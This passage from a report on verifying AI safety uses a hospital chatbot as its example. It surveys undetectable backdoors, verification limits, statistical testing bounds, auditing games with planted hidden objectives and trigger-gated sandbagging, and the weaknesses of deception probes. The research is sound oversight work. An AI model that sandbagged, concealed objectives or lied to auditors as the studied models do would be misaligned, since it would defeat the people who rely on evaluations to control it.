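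An auditor with white-box access might notice the component that checks signatures. The second method prevents this for a narrower class of networks, in which the trainer sets the first layer at random and trains only the last. The trainer draws the random numbers for the first layer from a slightly skewed distribution. Even an auditor who has all the weights and training data cannot tell them from numbers drawn from the correct distribution without solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The proof covers only this training method, not the methods companies use to train large language models.

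Großmann describes a related 2026 result by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient input filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

These theorems concern deliberate sabotage and don't suggest that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors by accident. But they mean that passing a set of tests, and in some cases even a full inspection of the weights, cannot rule out a backdoor planted by a capable developer. A verifier could check the training process instead. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the verifier would then have to supply the random numbers used in training or get proof that the trainer had drawn them honestly. This would mean verifying what the developer did, and tools such as zero-knowledge proofs may help with that.

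### Systems built to be checked

Melo and colleagues do not conclude that safe AI is impossible. They recommend that developers build systems from components already proven to have a desired property, joined by operations that preserve it, instead of trying to judge arbitrary systems. For example, to guarantee that a model's output is a number between 0 and 1, a developer can add a final step that limits it to that range. More generally, a second program can check every output and replace any that fails with a harmless default. This works for any model that always stops, even one that is poorly understood.

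The simple program that blocks doses above a pharmacist's limits is a judge of this kind. Using one takes extra computation and makes some answers less useful. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the hardest part in practice.

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, applies a similar idea to agents. The agent's program cannot act directly and must submit a structured request, such as a request to send an email to a particular address. A separate gate then checks whether the agent has permission. Rice's theorem does not rule out this check, because the gate does not have to predict what the program will do. McCann gives the example of an agent whose outgoing emails are filtered for sensitive data, such as patient records, and which instead puts the data into a web address and visits it. That web request would also have to pass through his gate. But the gate would still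 have to recognise patient records inside an address, or else forbid most addresses, and recognising them brings back part of the original problem. McCann, who works for a company called Mashin, acknowledges that the gate will enforce whatever policy it is given, even a bad one.

Another way round Rice's theorem is to let the checker answer "unknown". The theorem rules out a checker that always answers yes or no and is always right, but a checker that sometimes answers "unknown" can be right whenever it answers yes or no. Linux has a verifier like this for eBPF programs, which extend the operating system's core. It accepts only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe.

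Pérez-Acle shows that any reliable checker must leave out some safe programs. Someone can always write a program that searches for the checker's approval of itself and misbehaves only if it finds it. A reliable checker never approves this program, so the program never misbehaves and is a safe program left out. Simple rules can leave out many more. A rule that admits only systems containing no forbidden action anywhere let through 71.9% of all possible safe systems with three states and 47.3% of those with five. A programmer whose eBPF program fails can usually rewrite it until it passes, but a developer whose trained model comes back as "unknown" has no lines to rewrite and may have to retrain it.

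Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, rejects the approach of Melo and colleagues. He grants that a verifier can check one fixed, finite system, but objects that a generally intelligent system would rewrite itself, and that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. Melo and colleagues could reply that developers should allow only changes known to preserve safety. A system restricted in this way would not count as general under Gumbau Mezquita's definitions, but a hospital does not need its chatbot to be general in this sense.

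The four papers by Gumbau Mezquita, McCann, Pérez-Acle and Großmann are probably unreviewed. Gumbau Mezquita calls his a preprint, and the other three do not name a journal or conference. *Scientific Reports* published a version of the paper by Melo and colleagues in 2025. The theorems of Turing and Rice are not in doubt, so the main question about the newer papers is whether their premises fit the systems that companies deploy.

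Gumbau Mezquita's premise of unlimited self-modification fits deployed models poorly, because their weights usually stay the same until the developer releases an update, and a regulator can insist on checking each release. The premise would fit better if agents began to rewrite their own code between checks. McCann assumes that agents write and run programs in general-purpose languages such as Python, which is already true of many coding agents but not of a chatbot that only returns text. Pérez-Acle's main theorem assumes that nothing limits how long a program may run. Most companies do set limits, so his result about how hard it is to check programs under a time limit is more relevant to them. He also says that his theorems do not give a probability of harm.

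### What verifiers have proved about neural networks

Researchers have proved useful things about small networks. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and about 13,000 parameters, and uses five measurements of the aircraft's situation to score five possible pieces of advice. Katz and colleagues used these networks in 2017 to test their verifier. One rule they checked was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Engineers can write this rule as inequalities on the inputs and outputs, and a proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated range.

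Many verifiers calculate with ranges instead of single inputs. For example, a verifier might try to prove that a toy network with output max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) never gives a negative result when its input x is between 0 and 1. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so these ranges alone allow an output as low as −0.5. The verifier therefore splits the range of x at 0.5. When x is at most 0.5, the second term is zero, so the output cannot be negative. When x is larger, the first term is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.5, so again the output cannot be negative. These two calculations cover infinitely many inputs, but the number of splits can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

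Early attempts to verify ACAS Xu took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. An annual contest now allows 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 contest, which set 3,618 problems in all. The table gives four of that contest's sets of networks. The tools may run out of time on these problems.

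| Networks | What they do | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classify sentences, including medical ones | 4,000 | Variations on a sentence all get the right label |
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft how to turn | 13,000 | The advice obeys ten rules |
| Vision transformers | Recognise objects in tiny images | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a very slight change to every pixel |
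| VGGNet16 | Recognises objects in photographs | 138 million | The label survives slight changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The scoring rewards caution. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150, so a tool gains by guessing only if it is more than about 94% likely to be right. Verifiers can have bugs too, and one set of problems contains violations that are deliberately hard to find. A tool that reports a proof for one of these problems almost certainly has a fault. Such checks are even more useful because an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, wrote most of the program that came second in 2026, working over two months.

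Rounding is a further problem because many proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. The organisers changed their rules in 2026 because their margin for rounding allowed two contradictory answers to both count as correct.

Progress looks greater than it is when measured by the number of parameters. VGGNet16 is large, but each problem concerns small changes to a single photograph. The vision transformers are closer in design to language models, but they were cut down to two or three layers to make verification manageable. They label only about 60% of images correctly in a test with ten categories. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGGNet16. A claim about everything it might write also covers far more inputs than a claim about small changes to one photograph.

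The safeNLP networks come closest to the hospital's problem. Their designers took medical sentences and produced variations with typing errors, changed words and paraphrases. A separate language model turned each variation into a point described by 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box that contained all the points. The verifier tries to prove that the small safeNLP network gives the right label to every point in the box. The designers suggest that such networks could screen messages before they reach a larger model. But the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a parent's misspelt question may well fall outside the box.

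### No agreed formula for deception

Even a verifier that could handle the largest models would need a precise statement to prove, and "does not deceive" has no agreed formal definition. If a chatbot wrongly tells a patient that a branded painkiller works better than a generic one, the cause could be a mistake or a hidden objective, and a rule about outputs alone cannot distinguish between them.

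Deceiving someone ordinarily means deliberately making them believe something false. A formal definition has to specify what it means for an AI model to have beliefs and intentions, and include a way to predict how the audience will interpret the model's words. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a definition, based on a causal model of the agent and its audience. To apply it to a large language model, a verifier would need a reliable way to identify the model's beliefs and intentions, and researchers have not agreed on one. They may also disagree about whether a true but misleading answer, or a convenient silence, should count as deception.

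Großmann finds a similar ambiguity in the idea that AI should do what people intend. An intention may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have approved of. Unless someone fixes the meaning in advance, almost any bad result can be called unintended afterwards. Großmann's position paper also argues that human values do not provide a single, stable target. A regulator can see the difficulty with deception, which is a much narrower matter than human values, without accepting that argument.

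The usual alternative is to prove a different property. The hospital could require every statement about a drug to match an official database, which a program can check. But this would test accuracy rather than honesty, because a chatbot that mentioned only the facts favouring one manufacturer would pass, and an honest chatbot could fail if the database was out of date. Pérez-Acle advises people who write such rules to require observable actions, because a finite record can show whether the system complied. A log could prove that the chatbot showed a patient the database entry before recommending a painkiller, but it could not prove why the chatbot chose that brand.

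## What a run of clean tests can show

Nobody can yet prove that the hospital chatbot never gives lethal advice, so the regulator may settle for the weaker claim that it does so in at most one conversation in 100,000. A sample of test conversations can support such a claim, but the sample has to be larger than most people would guess, and the conditions the result depends on often don't hold for AI models. The evidence here is about what a system does, not how its developer behaves.

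### The rule of three

Suppose the chatbot gives a lethal answer with probability p in each conversation. It gets through one test cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a completely clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians stop taking a value of p seriously once a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance, so the highest value they still allow solves

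(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After n clean tests, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate may still be 0.1%. It may also be far lower, or zero, and there is no way to determine which from the tests alone. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that handles ten million requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day.

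| Clean tests | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at ten million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,667 | 6,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

If the chatbot answered all of the company's 5,000 dosing questions safely, its rate of lethal advice could still be sixty times the rate the company claims. If it gave one lethal answer, the upper bound on that rate would rise to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests. The company would then need about 470,000 tests with no further failures to support its claim, instead of 300,000 with none.

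### Aircraft and reactors

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI, when computers began to control aircraft. A common requirement for critical aircraft equipment was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

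*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years for it to fail, and with 10,000 copies running at once they would still wait 114 years for the first failure.

They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to become reliable enough, and the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

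The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. A hospital that uses a second language model to check the first should expect the same problem, particularly if both were trained on much the same text.

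Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's prior beliefs and update them as evidence arrives. If an observer with no prior opinion watches a program run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only 50%. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failure. A strong prior belief could make up for a shorter test, but that belief would need its own evidence. For example, by their formula, a development method that has succeeded in all eight of its previous projects has a 90% chance of succeeding in the next.

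Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a lower standard of reliability or give up trying to measure it by experiment, and they like neither option. Regulators have done some of each. The aviation standard that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical limit on software errors and instead prescribed good practice in design and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini consider this insufficient. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, assessors were never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection a reactor needs must come from separate safety systems. By the rule of three, showing that software meets a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests, which is practical for a system that only has to decide when to shut a reactor down.

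The hospital could divide the work in the same way by using the program that blocks doses above a pharmacist's limit as a filter. Suppose 3,000 clean tests show that the chatbot gives lethal answers in at most one in 1,000 conversations, and the filter then blocks all 300 lethal answers it is tested on, which shows that it misses at most one in 100. Together, the chatbot and filter would let through a lethal answer in at most one in 100,000 conversations. Showing this would take 3,300 tests instead of 300,000, although confidence in the combined figure is nearer 90% than 95%. But a chatbot with a clean record has produced no lethal answers to try on the filter, so the testers have to write their own, and the calculation fails if the chatbot's real mistakes look different.

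The number of tests needed has become less of an obstacle. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and noted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They also denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing could establish. But they wrote that as tests get longer, more depends on the test equipment working and the answers being marked correctly. A company can easily generate 300,000 chatbot conversations, but a pharmacist reading one a minute would need 5,000 hours to mark them. If the company used another model as the marker and it missed half of all lethal answers, the bound would double to 6/n.

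### Miles on the road

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same equation to self-driving cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

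*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The warning is reasonable in general but barely affects these two figures. Kalra and Paddock did not use the normal distribution for the 275 million miles, and the 8.8 billion miles would include about 96 deaths, enough for the distribution to work well.

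In "Driving to Safety", Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish that self-driving cars are safe before release. They recommend adding simulations, scenario tests and pilot schemes, along with regulations that can change as evidence comes in. Even with these measures, they expect some uncertainty to remain when the cars go on sale.

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Alphabet, has since come close to RAND's lower figure. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, still too few for the company to report fatal crashes separately. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was killed by another car.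 Few people would blame the Waymo, but RAND's benchmark includes road deaths regardless of who caused them, so this one counts. Waymo now sells more than 500,000 rides a week, so much of this evidence has come from carrying the public rather than from tests before release.

### When the bound does not hold

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use, that they are independent of one another, that the system stays the same, and that users are not searching for failures.

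The bound does not apply to any part of real use that the tests leave out. Suppose the testers never tried one kind of conversation, such as a parent mixing two languages, which makes up a tenth of real use, and the chatbot gives lethal advice in 1% of those conversations. Its overall rate is then at least one in 1,000, even if 30 million tests of other kinds find no lethal advice. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that the reliability of the same operating system differed greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to another. If a model can recognise tests and behaves differently in them, the bound can fail even if every test question comes from a real patient.

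Tests that are not independent provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests. A company might produce 3,000 tests by rewording 100 questions 30 times each. If the chatbot treats all the rewordings of a question the same way, the company has in effect run only 100 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.1%.

Earlier tests may no longer count once a system has been changed. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except another long run without failure. This is a problem for chatbots, because retraining a model to correct one answer can change its others. A regulator may decide that most of the old evidence still applies after a small update, but that decision rests on a judgement about the update, which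 the statistics alone do not support. Waymo's mileage goes back to 2019, so it probably combines the records of many versions of the software.

The average failure rate is almost irrelevant when users search for failures. After a week of trying, an attacker could find a message that only one patient in a billion would type by chance. Once he posts it online, thousands of people can copy it, and a failure that testers correctly estimated to be very rare becomes common without any change to the model.

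### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a test that records only "safe" or "lethal" doesn't show how likely a dangerous answer is. One question might produce a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts and another once in a billion, yet both will usually pass a single test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, use these differences to predict failures that have not yet appeared.

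They define a question's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They estimate this for every question in a sample, take the ten highest values, and measure how quickly the highest value rises as the sample grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that if the highest probability is written as a power of ten, its exponent should shrink by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

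Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 questions has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10^−4. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of 10^−2, and the worst of 100,000 will produce the dangerous answer one time in ten. A developer could make this prediction from 1,000 questions without having seen a dangerous answer.

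Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic's own models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Over all these settings, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% when they used 900 questions to forecast 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions instead of the worst ten. A regulator would probably prefer forecasts that are too high to ones that are too low.

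Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular dangerous sentence, a figure a researcher can read directly from the model. A regulator who sees only the model's text would have to ask it each question many times. Jones and colleagues tried this with 10,000 questions and at least 100 answers to each. About three times in four, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would pass 50%. They also forecast how often a model would choose options such as resisting shutdown when given different instructions. Those tests used multiple-choice questions, and the researchers acknowledge that a model's choices there may not match what it does in open-ended work.

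The forecasts depend on only ten questions, so an unlucky sample can make them wrong. They also assume that later questions come from the same source as the sample, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to the model's replies. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the sample. At that ratio, 3,000 tests would cover three million requests, or about seven hours of traffic for a service that receives ten million a day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but checking a forecast for billions of requests would cost too much. Butler and Finelli's warning applies here, since a reliability model that is accurate over the range people can test may be wrong beyond it.

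Forecasting works when the worst questions get gradually worse as the sample grows, but some failures give no warning. A backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase, for example, leaves no trend in the sample to extrapolate. Forecasting is therefore more useful against ordinary unreliability than against a fault that someone has deliberately hidden.

### Claims that sampling can settle

Sampling works well when failures are fairly common and the use is fixed. If pharmacists mark 2,000 of the chatbot's conversations, chosen at random from a month of real use, and find errors in 100 of them, the error rate for that month was between about 4% and 6%. The regulator can repeat this after every update.

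The precision of a bias measurement also depends on the sample size. For a hiring tool that picks 40% of men and 30% of women, a sample of 1,000 applicants of each sex gives a 95% interval for the impact ratio of about 0.66 to 0.85, so the true ratio could be on either side of the 0.8 threshold. With 10,000 of each, the interval is 0.72 to 0.78, which is entirely below the threshold, though the result applies only to similar applicants. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) accepts that measuring reliability isn't always practical, but argues that engineers should do it wherever they can, because those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

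Road crashes are common enough too. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that self-driving cars injure people no more often than human drivers do, and that their hundred cars could cover that distance in two months. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, has since studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes over the whole distance, compared with about 203 for human drivers, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

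The average still hides some variation. Clubic notes that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own newer figures show 82% fewer injury crashes, but they cover a limited range of driving. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that the comparison leaves out motorways, comes from cities where it hardly ever snows, and does not adjust for the time of day. Judging Waymo's safety in a city with icy roads would require a separate sample from that city.

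## Experiments in which auditors search for planted faults

Sampling cannot establish the last claim on the health regulator's list, that the hospital chatbot has no hidden objective, so the regulator might hire experts to look for one. The reliability of a clean report depends on the experts' miss rate, the share of faulty models that they pass. Nobody can measure this rate on models in service, because nobody knows how many of those are faulty, and counting the faults discovered later gives only a minimum. The only direct way to measure it is to plant faults and count how many the experts find, much as airports test their screeners with dummy weapons.

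Suppose the regulator obtains twenty chatbots, ten of which someone has trained to promote one manufacturer's painkiller. The experts identify six of the ten but also flag three of the clean ones, so their miss rate is 40% and their false-alarm rate is 30%. The regulator needs both figures, since experts who flagged every chatbot would miss nothing. Even a perfect score on so few models would prove little, because experts who found all ten faults could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

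Researchers call this kind of experiment an auditing game. The games described here concern what models do, and only one of the experiments below tests a developer's conduct.

### One objective and four teams

Companies train language models partly with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. Reward models have biases. One might give long answers high scores even when a short answer would be more useful. Samuel Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, and not to admit doing so. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, note that the model also exploited biases that its training had left out. This suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than just a list of habits.

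Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it messages failed.

Only one team worked without the weights, and it also lacked the training data, so this result is limited evidence for white-box access, although people often cite it for that. The data may have mattered more, since a team that can search the training documents may not need to understand the weights at all. The game also included no clean decoy models, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

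### Models that underperformed on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem that the UK's AI Security Institute set its auditors. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, performed below their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three performed to their full ability, but two of these had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that the red team hoped would arouse suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

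In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only Oak correctly. They judged all three harmless models faulty, each with more than 90% confidence, and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified two or three correctly on average. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the blue team exaggerated its confidence because the rules required high confidence to win.

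In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but now gave Oak only a 49% chance of sandbagging. Their final score was two out of five.

Reading transcripts misled the blue team about both sandbagging and harmless models. Cedar was sandbagging, but its wrong answers looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model. Yew, a harmless model, really was weak, with extra layers that made it look larger but did nothing. The blue team had the same model without the extra layers as a trusted reference. They expected Yew to do better than the reference because it looked larger, and took its ordinary failures for sandbagging. Trying different prompts worked no better. The blue team thought only a sandbagger would improve sharply when the prompt changed, but harmless models improved just as much, sometimes after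 prompts unrelated to the task.

Training was the most effective method. Taylor and colleagues report that fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct answer from a test restored its full performance on that test. Later analysis showed that the same method would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the one test where it sandbagged, but the blue team ran out of time to try it. A model that was not sandbagging also gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions, so a jump in the score was not proof of sandbagging. This matters a great deal to a regulator who wants to accuse someone of sandbagging, but less to one who only wants to know what a model can do, because the score after training is a better guide to its ability whether or not it was sandbagging before.

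The results also depended on how hard the red team tried. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, moderately suspected the other, and accused none of the three harmless models. The two games together involved ten models and one blue team, and Taylor and colleagues do not claim to have measured general detection rates.

### Automated auditors

Games with human auditors are slow, and people who have learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models to test it on. Most of the work used versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some models flattered users, for example, and others invented citations about AI safety or quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in four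 ways and trained every model not to admit to it. The agent questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only an ordinary chat interface, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used another model to write many fragments of text, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. Using it requires more control over the input than a public chat window offers, but does not require access to the weights.

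Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity did less well. One meant to make models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, because models began to claim faults they did not have and the agent spent time investigating them. Other internal tools helped in particular cases. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs by chatting, and in eight of 16 with a tool that breaks internal activity down into recognisable topics. It found the bias in 15 of 16 with a tool that needed no internal access.

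The agent sometimes had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One planted behaviour made a model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent read summaries that described exactly this, but concluded that the planted behaviour was flattery.

A run can count as successful even if it contains nine wrong guesses, so the 58% success rate is also less impressive than it sounds. And because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, the figure does not show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. Cooney and colleagues provide some evidence on false confessions. They asked the original Llama 3.3 70B direct questions about four of the behaviours planted in *AuditBench*, and in 17.5% to 20% of cases it gave a false confession to behaviour it had never been trained to show. The rate was at most 2.5% for two newer models from the Chinese company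 Alibaba. Cooney and colleagues also questioned a version of Llama with an objective similar to the one in the Marks game. Its answers confirmed a "hidden objective", denied a "secret objective", and then falsely confirmed a secret objective to take over the world.

| Experiment | Planted faults found | Clean models accused |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, four human teams | 3 of 4 teams found the objective | Not measured |
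| Taylor and colleagues, practice game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| The same researchers' main game, without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| The same main game, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, agent with chat only | 35.5% of runs | Not measured |
| The same agent with the best tool | 58.0% of runs | Not measured |

### How a linear probe works

Asking a model about its faults is unreliable, so some researchers look for signs of deception in its internal activity. As text passes through a language model, each layer represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A linear probe turns such a list into a single score:

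score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The values h₁ to hₙ come from the model. Researchers find the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b by training the probe on examples, so that deceptive answers score high and honest ones score low. Suppose each list of values has only two numbers, the weights are 2 and −1, and b is zero. The list (3, 1) then scores 5 and the list (1, 3) scores −1. With the threshold at 2, only the first sets off an alarm. To judge a whole answer, a probe can average the scores of all its words.

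Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential deception probe in 2025. They told a model to be either honest or deceptive, and trained the probe to distinguish the model's internal activity in the two cases. They tested the probe in situations where the model deceived people of its own accord, including one involving insider trading, according to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026).

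Seth and Sankarapu quote AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. An AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of honest answers, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive ones.

The second pair of figures may be too high. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the published code had set the threshold from the scores of individual words, although the probe classified whole answers. After they corrected this, the share of deceptive answers detected on one dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not change the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

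Even a probe that matched the original figures would be hard to use on a busy service. Suppose a hospital chatbot has ten million conversations a day and deceives the patient in one out of every 100,000. A probe that caught 95% of these would find 95 of the 100 deceptive conversations, but would also flag about 100,000 honest ones. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. An auditor with a few hundred test conversations would have far fewer alarms to check, but the chatbot might not deceive anyone in any of those conversations.

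### Whether probes recognise new kinds of lie

A regulator would want a probe to catch lies unlike those it was trained on, because there are no examples of a hidden objective that hasn't been found. Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute tested whether probes could do this, using 13 models they had trained to lie about themselves. For example, some models assumed that the user was a woman but denied making that assumption when asked. The researchers kept only conversations in which the model's written reasoning showed that it believed the opposite of what it told the user.

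The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. A probe built by Goldowsky-Dill's method scored 0.85 when prompts told models to lie, but only 0.52 on the models trained to lie. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe's scores still differed somewhat between lies and honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated them.

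A new probe, which examined the model as it answered the question "did you lie?", did somewhat better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Another language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had chosen conversations in which the reasoning revealed the lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several, but cannot support a confident claim about what a model believes.

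Goyal and colleagues found a similar drop. Across four open language models, their probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, the probe for Llama did no better than guessing. Extra training examples usually made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse. Access to the internal layer nearest the output gave nearly all of the benefit of white-box access. If this holds more widely, an auditor might settle for that layer alone when a company refuses to share the rest.

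Probes probably transfer badly because they learn to recognise something that accompanies the lies in their training examples. Most of these examples come from models told to lie, so a probe may detect the instruction instead of the lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes a probe with an AUROC of at least 0.998 that could not tell successful deception from failed attempts, apparently because it was responding to the kind of prompt. A chatbot with a hidden preference for one painkiller would have no instruction to lie in its prompt.

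Some evidence, however, suggests that models may have a common internal sign of lying. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the model was small and the lies all followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template rather than the lying. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) is more encouraging. Probes trained on ordinary falsehoods missed lies that told users what they wanted to hear, but a probe trained on every kind of lie in the study did well on all of them. A probe trained on varied enough examples may therefore be able to find the common sign.

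That set is difficult to collect. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) discusses Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 honest and dishonest answers from four models. In one part of it, models falsely deny knowing the answers to dangerous questions. Of three probes tested on that part, only the one trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies.

### A pilot with three kinds of internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu, whose inventory of 21 laws and frameworks appears earlier, want to combine probes with other internal evidence. They propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer makes a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons, and supports it with ordinary tests and three further kinds of evidence.

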